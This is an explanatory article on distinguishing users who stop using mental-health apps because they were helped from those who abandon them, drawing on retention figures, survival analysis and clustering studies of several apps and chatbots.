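# Telling graduation apart from dropout in mental-health app usage data

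## What a fall in use can mean

Mental-health apps offer help with problems such as anxiety, low mood or stress, through courses of exercises, mood diaries or, in newer apps, conversation with a chatbot. Most people who install one stop using it within weeks. Often that is a loss, and researchers and developers have mostly counted it as one, but some people stop because they have got the help they wanted. An app's usage records can look identical in both cases.

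Two invented users, Marta and Joel, install the same app for panic attacks on the same day. Each opens it daily for two weeks, then once a week for three weeks, then never again. Marta spends the first two weeks practising one exercise, in which she slows her breathing and stays where she is until the panic peaks and passes. After that, she opens the app only to check that she remembers the exercise. In week six she has a panic attack on a bus and gets through it without taking out her phone. Joel does the same exercise and feels no different. He keeps opening the app each week because it sends him reminders, then decides it is useless and stops, and he still has panic attacks.

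Marta and Joel each completed seventeen sessions, on the same dates, before they stopped using the app. Marta stopped because she can now manage without it, so her departure is a *graduation*. Joel's is an *abandonment* because he stopped without having got the help he wanted.

### What an app records

A *usage log* automatically records what somebody did in a program. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* (Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues, 2019) uses five counts from the servers of myCompass, a free Australian programme for mild to moderate depression, anxiety and stress: logins, mood-tracking entries, learning activities started, learning activities finished, and reminders received. Marta and Joel could have the same numbers for all five.

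The activities in myCompass draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to notice the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going and practise different ones. CBT delivered over the internet, usually as a series of modules, is called *iCBT*. *Understanding client engagement in digital mental health interventions* reports that meta-analyses of digital CBT have found reductions in anxiety, depression and panic symptoms, so it is plausible that some people leave such a programme better off.

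A service has to ask people how they feel, because a fall in use doesn't show it. The field commonly uses two short questionnaires, the *PHQ-9* for depression and the *GAD-7* for anxiety. Each item names a problem, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", and the person rates how often it has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The PHQ-9 has nine items and a range of 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 has seven items and a range of 0 to 21. Higher scores are worse, and on both scales mild symptoms start at 5 and moderate ones at 10. A small drop may only be measurement error, so researchers look for a "reliable change", one too large for such error to explain.

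People who stop using an app also tend to stop filling in its questionnaires. Of the 43,631 adults who signed up for myCompass over five years, 168 filled in the optional questionnaires at sign-up, 28 days and 56 days.

The field's terms for this come from Eysenbach's *The Law of Attrition* (2005), which separates *non-usage attrition*, when people stop using a programme, from dropout attrition, or more plainly *study dropout*, when they stop answering a study's questionnaires. Somebody can stop using a programme and still fill in questionnaires for months. Eysenbach guessed, though, that study dropout usually follows non-usage because "losing interest" causes both. That fits Joel well enough. Marta might ignore the questionnaires too, but her reason would be that the subject no longer takes up much of her week.

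Researchers also use two other terms loosely and often interchangeably. The first, *adherence*, is use measured against an amount set in advance, such as six of eight modules. The term comes from medicine, where it describes whether a patient's behaviour matches what the patient and clinician agreed. Sieverink, Kelders and van Gemert-Pijnen (2017), in *Clarifying the Concept of Adherence to eHealth Technology*, argued that measuring adherence requires the actual use, the intended use, and a justification for the intended use. Only 8% of the studies they reviewed supplied all three. Forbes, Keleher and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression*, repeat this figure but use only the first two in their own review. If nobody has justified the six-module target, a person who learned what she needed in module three and stopped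 there is "non-adherent" only because somebody chose the number six.

*Engagement* is a wider term for involvement with a programme, including attention, effort and feeling as well as recorded use. In *Perspectives of Clinical Researchers on Engagement With Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Oewel, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve American researchers who build these programmes. From the interviews, they distinguished visible engagement, which a team can capture, from invisible engagement, which it can't. The interviewees wanted people to keep practising the new behaviour in daily life, but they mostly measured moment-to-moment use of the technology. Marta on the bus is doing what they hoped for, but the log doesn't record it.

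### Where the idea of a good departure came from

To explain why people stop, Eysenbach's 2005 paper borrowed from Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas and tools spread. Rogers described two kinds of stopping, neither of which fits Marta. In replacement, a person drops one thing for a better one, as people dropped the Walkman for the iPod. In disenchantment, the person is simply dissatisfied.

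Eysenbach did come close to her case when he proposed a trial design in which researchers wait for the casual users to stop using the programme, then withdraw it from half of those who remain and compare the two halves. He noted that this design fails where learning carries over, as in education, because people keep what they have learned after the withdrawal. But he did not present lasting learning as a reason why somebody might leave.

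The next year, Christensen and Mackinnon (2006) suggested in a letter, *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, that "dropouts may well be e-attainers", people who stop once they have what they wanted. They were running a trial at the Australian National University of MoodGYM, a five-module online programme for depression. They wrote that many young people don't recognise "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety, and that a short visit to a website gives them a sort of mini-diagnosis. Some may have wanted only one module and never expected to complete all five. Christensen and Mackinnon credited the term "e-attainers" to a 2003 article by Martinez on attrition in online courses.

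The evidence for this was thin. Christensen and Mackinnon had early completion figures showing that people who had chosen to do all five modules were more likely to keep going than others, although almost everyone in every group had left by the end of the third module. That suggests intentions matter, but it doesn't show that the people who left had attained anything. Christensen and Mackinnon's example also differs a little from Marta's, because a teenager who leaves with a word for what she feels has met a goal without learning to do anything new. Sanatkar and colleagues later defined *e-attainment* as stopping because personal goals have been met, which covers more people than graduation does.

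By 2025 this idea was nearly standard, at least in principle. In *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025) report a consensus reached by ten experts and a ten-member panel who met in Rome after a literature search. They list e-attainment among the good reasons to disengage, and add that a person may have internalised the learning and be using it away from the screen, may be using other resources, or may have recovered. They recommend designing for disengagement once people have reached their goals, and they want studies to track and report both positive and negative reasons for leaving.

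They also argue that studies can't be compared because they define engagement differently and often withhold the raw usage data, and that a usage figure alone is weak evidence of how invested a person was. They recommend that every study report more than one measure, including at least one from the users themselves. They don't estimate how many departures are good ones. Their account is a consensus about what might be happening, reached by people who also agreed that the field has barely studied attrition.

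### Other ways to go quiet

People stop using an app for more reasons than the examples of Marta and Joel show, and several of those reasons are hard to class as either success or failure.

| What happened | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Learned a way of coping and now uses it without the app | Graduation, and e-attainment too |
| Got something smaller they came for, such as a name for how they felt | E-attainment without graduation |
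| The bad stretch ended by itself | Not graduation, though the person may feel the goal was met |
| Feels fine for now and will reopen the app when things get worse | A pause |
| Moved to another app, a therapist or a friend before this app had helped | Abandonment of the app, perhaps not of getting better |
| A clinician referred them to more intensive care | Abandonment by the letter, and often the right outcome |
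| Lost access before getting what they needed | Abandonment, with no judgement on the app implied |
| Became too unwell to carry on, or felt worse for using it | Abandonment, and the kind a service most needs to hear about |
| Found it useless, dull or a poor fit | Abandonment |

Five of these nine rows are kinds of abandonment, and the people in them need different things. For example, a free plan might bring back someone who couldn't pay, but it wouldn't help someone in a depressive episode.

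That last case isn't rare. In *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers*, Höfer, Wasem and colleagues (2026) surveyed people whose insurer had sent them an activation code for a certified mental-health app. Among those who hadn't finished the programme, or weren't sure whether they had, 43.6% agreed that they stopped because they were going through an acute phase of their disorder. That was more than twice the share who agreed that they stopped because they had already got the effect they wanted (about 18%). Respondents could agree with several reasons, and the question went only to this group, so the figures leave out people who completed the course and left content.

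Price is only one reason people lose access to an app. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) list server shutdowns, expired research grants and new paywalls. An update to a conversational agent can also change how it responds, so people who relied on the old version lose it even though the service stays up.

Pauses are probably the easiest to misread. Suchý, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *How People Integrate Mental Health Apps Into Everyday Self-Care*, interviewed 31 Czech users. One compared her app to a painkiller in the medicine cabinet, which you don't take every day but know is there. Others needed theirs mainly in autumn and winter and wanted a seasonal subscription. A company that counts customers as lost after thirty days without use would lose these seasonal users from its records every spring. Baykoca (2026), in *Why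 do we stop using health apps*, makes the same point about apps for long-term physical illness, where someone who opens the app only when symptoms worsen may be using it as intended.

The log can mislead in the opposite direction too. Christensen and Mackinnon mention the person who works through an open website under a new user name each visit. The server records this one diligent user as several people who each came once and left.

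### Getting better anyway

The case in the third row of the table usually gets too little attention. People tend to install an app like Marta's during a bad stretch, and bad stretches often end. Suppose Joel's attacks had faded in week five because he changed jobs. His log would be identical. His GAD-7 score might have fallen as far as Marta's, and he could honestly tell a researcher that he had reached his goal and no longer needed the app. He would count as an e-attainer, but he would have nothing to help him cope when the attacks returned.

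The Czech interviews include both kinds of people. Some carried techniques over into ordinary life, including a man of 52 who described telling himself that he would meditate for a few minutes without the app. Others stopped once the acute distress had passed and kept the app on the phone for next time, but had not made any of its practices their own. Suchý and colleagues count both getting through a difficult period and taking up lasting self-care as "positive disengagement". They take the phrase from *Rethinking (Dis)engagement in human-computer interaction*, in which O'Brien, Roll and colleagues object that designers usually treat disengagement as something to avoid. Grouping the two outcomes seems fair from the user's side, since the user feels better either way, but anyone asking whether the app taught something has to count them separately.

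We can't tell from these interviews how common each kind is. Suchý and colleagues included only people who had used an app for at least two weeks and excluded anyone in a current crisis. Two thirds of the participants had been using their app for over a year. Most people like Joel would not have volunteered.

Comparing a large group of app users with similar people who had no app shows roughly how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, but no such comparison exists for one person. About the best evidence available is what that person does when the panic returns, weeks or months after the last log entry.

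### Planning for people to leave

This matters most to designers who want people to need the app less over time. That aim has a history in the study of tutoring. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the word "scaffolding" for the way an adult helps a child with a task the child couldn't do alone. The adult handles the parts that are still too hard so that the child can concentrate on the parts within reach. *Fading* is the planned, gradual withdrawal of that support as the learner's skill grows.

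A tutor is in the room with the child, so if the child struggles after the tutor stops helping, the tutor sees it and can help again. An app designer isn't in the room. When a designer cuts an app's prompts from daily to weekly and use falls, the new schedule is working if the people leaving are mostly like Marta. If they are mostly like Joel, the schedule is making the app lose people faster, and the designer may mistake this for success. But if the designer assumes that everyone is like Joel, Marta gets streaks and reminders meant to pull her back to something she has outgrown.

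Kelly and colleagues want AI support agents to "scaffold then fade", starting with structured help and gradually handing over responsibility. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether this improves outcomes, and they would rather people kept some form of access than had it end completely, even if the ending were well planned. They also quote the American Psychological Association's ethics code, under which psychologists end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. A therapist is expected to know which of these applies, but all three would leave the same gap in a usage log.

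Conversational agents make it harder to tell graduation from dropout, because an open-ended chat has no endpoint and no set amount of use to fall short of. Terms such as "module" and "adherence" developed around courses that users can finish. Somebody who has learned to handle panic may also come back to a chat a month later to talk about a divorce, which would look like a relapse in a bare count of sessions.

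### The case for treating low use as failure

Many researchers would answer that this concern gives too much weight to the minority who stop using an app because it has helped them. In *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, Eysenbach (2006) replied to Christensen and Mackinnon that adoption and sustained use are "obvious prerequisites" for any technology to change outcomes. He cited a trial that linked an emergency department electronically to family doctors and found no reduction in the use of services. The published report had no detailed usage data, so readers could not tell whether the link was a bad idea or the doctors had hardly used it. On this view, explaining falling use as a sign of success risks giving developers an excuse for programmes that people don't want.

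The view is still the usual starting point. *The definition and measurement of engagement and adherence* (2026), an umbrella review of 61 earlier reviews, starts from the premise that low engagement and adherence limit what digital programmes can do. Some trial results also point that way. In *resiLIR HCP* (2026), a trial of a self-guided resilience programme for health workers, only 43.2% of participants met the adherence criterion, and meaningful improvements appeared mainly in the analysis of those who had followed the protocol. This support is weaker than it looks, because people who stick with a programme may have more time or motivation and might have improved more anyway. Smith and colleagues cite a review of digital programmes for depression in which nine of fourteen studies found that more engagement went with better outcomes, while the other five did not.

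The German survey probably supports the sceptics most. Among the same non-finishers, 55.5% agreed that they had lacked the motivation to continue and 39% that they had noticed no effect, compared with 18% who had already got what they wanted. Without other information about a user who has gone silent, abandonment would be a better guess than graduation.

But a guess about one user is a poor rule for a whole service, and the two sides disagree less than their exchange of letters suggests. Eysenbach argued that a programme nobody opens can't help anybody, and Christensen and Mackinnon argued that a person may not need all of it, which can both be true. In practice, they differ over how much use is enough. Smith and colleagues call this the "target dose" and want researchers to work it out separately for each programme, but nobody has done so for most programmes.

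## How quickly people stop, and what retention curves leave out

The case for treating low use as failure rests largely on how fast people stop. The best-known figures, now old, come from Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019). *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* covers 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installs. The data ran from August 2017 to July 2018 and came from SimilarWeb, which tracks app use among people who have agreed to it. In the median of the 59 apps with retention figures, 69.4% of the people who opened the app on the day they installed it opened it again the next day, 3.9% opened it on day 15, and 3.3% opened it on day 30.

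No panel of similar size seems to have replaced this one. In 2024, *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort* still relied on it for data on real-world retention.

The figures also undercount people who still use the app, because a person counts towards day 30 only by opening it on that exact day. Someone who opens it every Sunday has a one in seven chance of being counted. Suppose Marta and Joel used their app daily from day 0 to day 13, then on days 20, 27 and 34. Neither would be counted on day 30, even though both would use the app again four days later.

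Looser definitions of retention give higher figures. Sanatkar and colleagues cite a review of eleven programmes in which 7% to 42% of people who signed up were still moderate users four to six weeks later, while 0.5% to 28.6% completed the whole programme. The developers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, reported that 41.6% of users were still using it after a month and 19.4% after six months.

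### Why trials lose fewer people

In November 2025, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a meta-analysis by Claudia Liu and colleagues of 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. According to AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025), 92.4% of participants activated their app and 61.8% met their trial's standard for adherence. Attrition was 18.6% at the end of treatment and 28.4% at later follow-up. HCPLive's coverage of the paper, *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), gives an attrition rate of 17% for trials of face-to-face psychotherapy.

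Attrition in the meta-analysis means study dropout, so the 18.6% can't be compared directly with the 96.7% of users who were missing from the median app on day 30. Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) explains that it counts people who didn't complete a questionnaire after the trial. The 18.6% is also an average of rates that vary widely. Its prediction interval, the range in which a new trial's rate would probably fall, runs from 2.4% to 68.3%.

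Adherence is the closer comparison with the panel, but only a quarter of the trials reported it, and those with poor adherence may have been the most likely to leave it out. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a January 2026 review of 23 studies, reports the two kinds of loss separately. A median of 18.4% of participants were lost to follow-up, and a median of 18.7% didn't complete the programme. The similar medians don't show that the same people were lost to follow-up and failed to complete the programme.

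Trials also change how much people use a programme. Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement*, compared published reports on unguided programmes with independent records of the public's use of the same programmes. In eleven comparisons, the published reports came from studies in which researchers recruited participants and gave them questionnaires before and after. Use in those studies was a median of 4.06 times the real-world figure, though the ratio varied widely. In three other papers, researchers only observed ordinary users, and the ratios were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27, so published figures and independent records roughly agree outside trials.

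People who volunteer for a trial may be more motivated, and phone calls and assessments may encourage them to continue. The programme is the same in or out of a trial, so a good part of what keeps people using it has little to do with its quality or whether they still need it. In a trial, Marta might have kept opening her app until week eight out of politeness, and the researchers would have recorded better retention.

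### Agents built on language models

Completion rates vary just as widely in trials of therapy chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review from November 2025, found rates of roughly 50% to 85%. Most of the evidence concerns older, scripted systems. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, included no trials of chatbots built on modern large language models, and only some of its trials reported dropout or log-ins.

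*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, November 2026) is one of the few studies to follow users of a newer kind of agent. The agent, Clare, runs on a version of the Llama language model, and people can phone or text it. The data go back to the winter of 2023–24. Of 527 people who completed the first survey, 369 registered and 348 actively used Clare. Only 53 of the 348 (15.2%) met the criteria for the four-week sample, and 21 (6.0%) met those for the eight-week sample.

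These figures mix non-usage with study dropout, because a person had to both keep using Clare and complete the questionnaires to be counted among the 53. Even among those 53, average messages fell from 10 in the first week to 2.7 in the fourth, and calls fell from 1.8 to 0.4.

An earlier paper on the same people, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, found that those who didn't complete the study had reported more distress at the start than those who did. This argues mildly against counting them as graduates, since people in more distress presumably needed to improve more. But the researchers have no scores from the time they left.

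*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, 2026) analysed 5,082 paying American users of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men, and reported that users came back after 92.6% of sessions. McAlister's employer works for Mental as its paid scientific team, but a bigger problem is that the figure is a share of sessions, most of which come from heavy users. Each user has only one last session, so an app whose users average about twelve sessions will score above 90% even if they all eventually leave. The figure therefore doesn't show the opposite of the Clare results, though it may at first seem to.

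About 31% of users had a single session and 25% had ten or more. People also came back after roughly 88% of the sessions they rated one star out of five, so returning doesn't prove satisfaction. McAlister adds that frequent return may reflect overreliance on the agent.

### Reading a retention curve

A *retention curve* plots the share of users still using an app against the time since they started. Researchers usually build it with survival analysis, a set of methods first used to study how long patients live, and treat leaving the app as the event instead of death.

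The *hazard* is the chance that someone still using the app stops in a given period. Suppose 100 people start and 20 leave on the first day. The hazard that day is 20 out of 100, or 0.2. If 8 of the remaining 80 leave on the second day, the hazard is 0.1. The retention curve is the product of the daily chances of staying, so after two days it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

Now suppose that 12 of the 72 remaining users signed up only two days before the researchers collected the data. They hadn't left by then, but nobody knows what they did on day three. This is called *censoring*, which means that observation ended before the event. Counting the 12 as departures would make the app look worse than it is, and counting them as permanent users would make it look better. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes them for the two days they were observed and then drops them from the calculation.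 If 6 of the other 60 leave on day three, the hazard is again 0.1, and the curve falls to 0.72 × 0.9, or about 65%.

Sinha, Cheng and Kadaba (2022), in *Adherence and Engagement With a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Conversational Agent*, applied this to 49 people with chronic pain and symptoms of depression or anxiety. Each had eight weeks of free access to a version of the chatbot Wysa that included human coaches. The event was "complete disengagement", the last day someone used the app before stopping for the rest of the study. The median time to disengagement was 51 days, and 70% of users had not yet disengaged by day 30. About ten of the 49 (20%) were still using the app when the eight weeks ended, so their times are censored.

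The 70% is far higher than the panel's 3.3%. Some of the gap probably reflects better retention, since a coordinator had recruited these people in a clinic and the app reminded them twice a day at times they chose. But part of it comes from how retention was counted. A person who used Wysa on day 5 and day 40 but on no day between would count as retained on day 30 in the Wysa study and as absent in the panel.

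### How long a silence counts as leaving

Users rarely announce that they have left. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018) reports that in one commercial video game, only 1% of players who had been inactive for over a year had deleted their accounts. So analysts choose an *inactivity window*, the number of days without use after which they count a user as having left.

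*User Engagement in Mobile Health Applications* (Olaniyi, Fernández del Río and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off in choosing how long users must be inactive before they are labelled as gone, using records from a training app for birth attendants in India and Ethiopia. A short window wrongly labels many people who will return, while a long one is more accurate but identifies departures later, when people are harder to win back. One method in the paper picks the shortest window that keeps two errors within limits somebody has to choose. In the paper, at most 30% of the people labelled as gone may come back, and those people may account for at most 10% of activity such as time spent in the app.

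The choice matters a great deal for mental-health apps, where irregular use is common. Among Mental users with at least two sessions, the average gap between sessions was 12.8 days. A seven-day window would declare many of them gone after almost every conversation. Here is how three common windows would class some invented users:

| User | Days silent | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
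|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to an agent about every 13 days | 10 | Gone | Active | Active |
| Marta or Joel, on day 100 | 66 | Gone | Gone | Active |
| Needs the app only in autumn and winter, seen in August | 150 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Deleted the app yesterday in disgust | 1 | Active | Active | Active |

The 30-day window works best here, but it still gets the last two wrong. Long windows also require long records. An eight-week study is too short to observe 90 days of inactivity, and a 30-day window can confirm only departures in the first 26 days.

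Even 90 days may be too short a gap to count as dropout, because people often return to a health app after three months away. Lin, Althoff and Leskovec (2018), in *I'll Be Back*, studied over a million users of Argus, an app for tracking things like exercise, weight and sleep, over 31 months. They found that 76% of users came back after more than 30 days away, and 58% after more than 90. Those who returned behaved like new users, with a burst of activity that then tailed off. The percentages cover only people whose history with the app was longer than the 30 or 90 days in question. Everyone in the study had also used Argus for at least a week, so it leaves out people who quit in the first few days, who make up most of the losses in the mental-health panel.

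The window can also be set separately for each user. Olaniyi and colleagues suggest comparing each silence with the same user's earlier gaps, and treating it as unusual if it is longer than about nine in ten of them. This would suit the person who talks to an agent every thirteen days, but it would work badly for Marta. After two weeks of daily use, her first week-long gap would be flagged as unusual, although she was right to cut down. Any app that fades its support on purpose would have this problem with every user for whom the fading worked.

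### One curve, many explanations

Even if an analyst has found the right window and knows exactly who left and when, the curve can't show why they left. If we assume for simplicity that people leave only by graduating or abandoning the app, the total hazard on any given day is the sum of a graduation hazard and an abandonment hazard, and the log records only that sum.

In the small example above, 6 of 60 people left on day three, which gave a hazard of 0.1. If all six were graduates, the graduation hazard was 0.1 and the abandonment hazard was zero. If all six had given up, the two values were reversed. If three had graduated and three had given up, both hazards were 0.05. The curve falls from 72% to about 65% in every case. The split doesn't affect the curve on any other day either, so it can change from one day to the next without showing up in the curve.

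By the panel's medians, 967 of every 1,000 people who install a typical app have left by day 30, if we assume for simplicity that anyone absent is gone for good. Anywhere from none to all of those 967 could be graduates. Data from a million users would let an analyst draw the retention curve almost perfectly, but it wouldn't narrow that range.

Researchers do use retention curves to infer why people stay or leave. Sinha and colleagues take the long retention in their study as a sign that people found Wysa helpful, although twice-daily reminders would also keep people coming back, as they did with Joel. Baumel and colleagues found that apps for breathing exercises had a median retention of 0.0% on day 30, against 4.7% for meditation apps. They suggest that people may stop once they have learned the exercise, which would make the worst retention in the study a sign of success. They may be right,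 since a breathing exercise is quick to learn and most meditation apps supply recordings for repeated use. But the curve would also drop to zero if people left because the app had little in it or because the exercise didn't help.

### Does timing help?

When people leave, as shown on the retention curve, may help distinguish graduates from dropouts. Someone who stops on day two has had little time to learn anything, so the earliest leavers are probably not graduates.

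The panel's figures allow a rough test. Of the 1,000 people, 306 didn't open the app on day 1. Another 655 had gone by day 15, and only 6 more by day 30. Each row of this table adds a stricter assumption about how soon anyone could graduate:

| Assumption | Fewest graduates | Most graduates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 967 |
| Nobody who was gone by day 1 had graduated | 0 | 661 |
| Nobody who was gone by day 15 had graduated | 0 | 6 |

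If the last assumption were true, at most 6 of the 967 departures would be graduations, which would nearly settle the matter in favour of the sceptics.

But this is a strong assumption with little support. Some people could learn a breathing exercise in an evening, and some very short treatments have worked in trials. Others have already practised the technique with a therapist or in another app and need only a refresher. The assumption also treats absence as departure, which matters most for people who are gradually using the app less. Marta was absent on day 15, between her daily sessions and her first weekly one, so this rule would count her as gone by then and therefore as having given up.

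We also can't use timing to raise the lower figure, which is zero in every row, because we would have to assume that some of the people who stayed longest learned something. Joel stayed as long as Marta and learned nothing that helped him. People also stay because they have paid for a year or because they keep getting reminders.

An analyst could also assume a shape for each hazard, for example that people who dislike an app mostly leave in the first days, while graduations begin slowly and peak around week six. A statistical model could then divide the curve between the two and produce a precise-looking number of graduates, but that number would depend almost entirely on the assumed shapes. If a free trial ran out in week six, the model would count people who left because they didn't want to pay as graduates.

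The other shortcut is to borrow a share from another study. In the German survey, 18% of non-finishers already had the effect they wanted, and the same share of the 967 would be about 174 people. But the survey respondents had received an activation code from their insurer, while most of the 967 had installed a free app on their own and stopped using it within two weeks. Getting the wanted effect is also a looser standard than being able to manage without the app. The figure of 174 is therefore a guess, though perhaps a better one than 0 or 967.

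Lin and colleagues could get closer to the reasons people stopped because Argus recorded an outcome as well as use. People logged their weight, and those who came close to their goal were more likely to stop using the app soon afterwards. Some returned later, after regaining weight. By the definitions used here, their first departure was e-attainment, but their return suggests it wasn't graduation. Log-in dates alone would have shown only two periods of use with a gap between them. In a mental-health app, the closest equivalent to a weight log is a symptom questionnaire, but once people stop filling it in, someone has to contact them to find out how they are.

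## Usage patterns compared with symptom scores

Researchers can compare usage logs with symptom scores in programmes that have scores for at least some users. If people who used a programme only briefly improved as much as people who kept using it, some of those who left early may have graduated. If they improved less, there is more reason to treat low use as failure.

Most of these studies start by sorting users into groups. *Clustering* methods use a computer to group people with similar records, such as those who log in often but finish few exercises. Researchers don't define the groups beforehand, but name them afterwards based on what their members have in common.

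### Looking for e-attainers in myCompass

Sanatkar and colleagues hoped that clustering would reveal which short-term users of myCompass were e-attainers. For that they needed repeated scores, which they had only for the 168 people who answered all three times and another 861 who answered at sign-up and 28 days but not at 56. The researchers clustered these two samples separately, and three similar groups emerged in each. These are the averages over two months for the sample of 168:

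| Group | People | Logins | Mood entries | Learning activities finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 74 | 11 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Trackers | 69 | 36 | 34 | 0.8 |
| Super users | 25 | 39 | 35 | 4.5 |

Depression and anxiety scores fell in all three groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The larger sample gave the same result, although its moderate users had logged in only about five times. Sanatkar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect e-attainment, meaning that people use the programme for as long as they need it.

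They also found that people who answered only twice had slightly milder symptoms at sign-up than people who answered three times (average PHQ-9 scores of 10.50 and 11.64). In the abstract, they also call the difference in anxiety significant, but the overall test for anxiety gave P = .07, above the usual cut-off of .05. They suggest that people with milder problems may have reached their goals sooner, and that a trial would have mislabelled them as dropouts.

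A low average sign-up score among people who dropped out is weak evidence that they had reached their goals, because the score shows only where they started. Someone who signed up with a score of 10 and left disappointed would lower the average just as much as someone with the same score who left satisfied. These people had also dropped out of the study, not necessarily the programme, so some may still have been using it.

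As a rough check, the people who left myCompass soonest probably didn't have the mildest symptoms, although they should have if milder symptoms led people to finish sooner. More than half of all sign-ups used myCompass only once, yet the average PHQ-9 score across everyone who signed up was 11.28, close to that of the people who answered three times.

The equal improvement is also hard to explain as graduation. In the larger sample, the moderates finished an average of 0.18 learning activities, so at least four in five finished none. myCompass teaches its techniques in these activities. The moderates may have learned something from tracking their moods, and Sanatkar and colleagues raise the possibility that the activities add little beyond tracking for some users. The moderates may also have got better without help from the programme, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison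 group.

The 1,029 people in the two samples are 2.4% of sign-ups, and some groups are small. The first sample had only 25 super users, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Among the few people who kept answering, the amount of use did little to predict who improved, but that is far from enough evidence to identify e-attainers.

### Heavy use followed by a quick exit

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Understanding Patterns of Engagement*, Chien, Enrique and colleagues (2020) studied 54,604 patients who used an iCBT programme for depression and anxiety made by SilverCloud Health. Four of the researchers worked for the company, and a fifth had co-founded it. The programme had eight core modules, and a trained human supporter gave each patient feedback for the first eight weeks. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every two weeks.

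The log showed which sections of the programme each patient used in each of 14 weeks. The researchers fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a patient is in some unseen state each week, such as engaged or not engaged, and that the state makes using each section more or less likely. Patients of the same type share the same chances of moving from one state to another. Five types fitted the records best:

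| Type | Patients | Estimated fall in PHQ-9 over 14 weeks | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low engagers | 19,930 (36.5%) | 5.03 | 39.5% |
| Late engagers | 11,674 (21.4%) | 4.41 | 54.8% |
| High engagers with rapid disengagement | 13,936 (25.5%) | 6.65 | 58.0% |
| High engagers with moderate decrease | 3,258 (6.0%) | 5.39 | 58.8% |
| Highest engagers | 5,799 (10.6%) | 5.88 | 66.9% |

The high engagers with rapid disengagement look the most like Marta, and their record fits somebody who learned quickly and left. They used the app heavily at first, then their use dropped faster than any other group's, and they had the largest estimated fall in both depression and anxiety. In their first two weeks, they were also more likely than other patients to use the core CBT tools, such as those for scheduling activities and challenging thoughts.

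But many people in this group can't have been graduates, because if 58.0% improved reliably, about 5,850 did not. Those who did improve may still have needed help, since the group's estimated average at week 14 was about 6 on the PHQ-9, which is in the mild range. Nobody checked how they coped afterwards. Some may also have stopped using the app when their supporter's eight weeks ended.

The pattern isn't much use for identifying which individuals improved either. Patients who left quickly after a strong start were about as likely to improve as patients who kept up fairly heavy use (58.0% against 58.8%), and only slightly more likely than the late engagers. These results count against treating every steep drop in use as a failure, but a service can't use the pattern to tell which of two patients with the same steep drop is doing well.

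The table probably overstates how much the early leavers improved. The average fall in PHQ-9 across all patients was 4.29, lower than the figure for any of the five types. An overall average can't be lower than every group's average, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations. The estimates by type cover the full 14 weeks and assume that missing scores followed the same pattern as those of similar patients who answered. They depend heavily on this assumption because about 42% of patients had fewer than three PHQ-9 scores. If the early leavers improved quickly and then levelled off, their estimated fall of 6.65 is too high. On the simpler measure of reliable improvement, the highest engagers did best and the low engagers did worst.

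### Did less use go with less benefit?

Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises based on CBT and related therapies. *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Hoffman, Flom and colleagues, 2023) clustered 202 Woebot users on 39 measures. The research team included staff of Woebot's maker. Most of the measures came from the app's log. The others were users' ratings of their working relationship with Woebot and one question, asked in week eight, about how far they had applied its suggestions in daily life.

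Depression scores fell most in the group that used the app least, labeled "efficient engagers" in the study. Their scores on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 with one fewer item, fell by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for "early utilizers" and 2.4 for "typical utilizers". About 71% of them said they had applied Woebot's suggestions to a large or very large extent, compared with 50% and 44% in the other groups. That question comes closer than anything in a usage log to measuring what Marta did on the bus.

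Still, only the difference from the typical utilizers was statistically significant, and the efficient engagers had started with the highest scores. By week eight, the three averages were fairly close, at about 5.0, 5.4 and 6.3. The study also formed the groups partly from week-eight ratings of Woebot. People who felt better by then might well have rated it more highly, which would have helped to put those who improved in the same group. Low use here also didn't mean leaving. More than half of the participants opened the app in the final week, and they could earn up to $100 for taking part in the study.

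Eberle, Baee and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral engagement patterns and psychosocial outcomes in web-based interpretation bias training*, studied a programme that trains anxious people to read ambiguous situations in less threatening ways. They used clustering to divide 697 users into a slower group, which spent more time on each task, and a quicker group. Anxiety fell about equally in both groups. Two months later, the quicker group had lost some of its improvement in negative interpretation, but the slower group had not.

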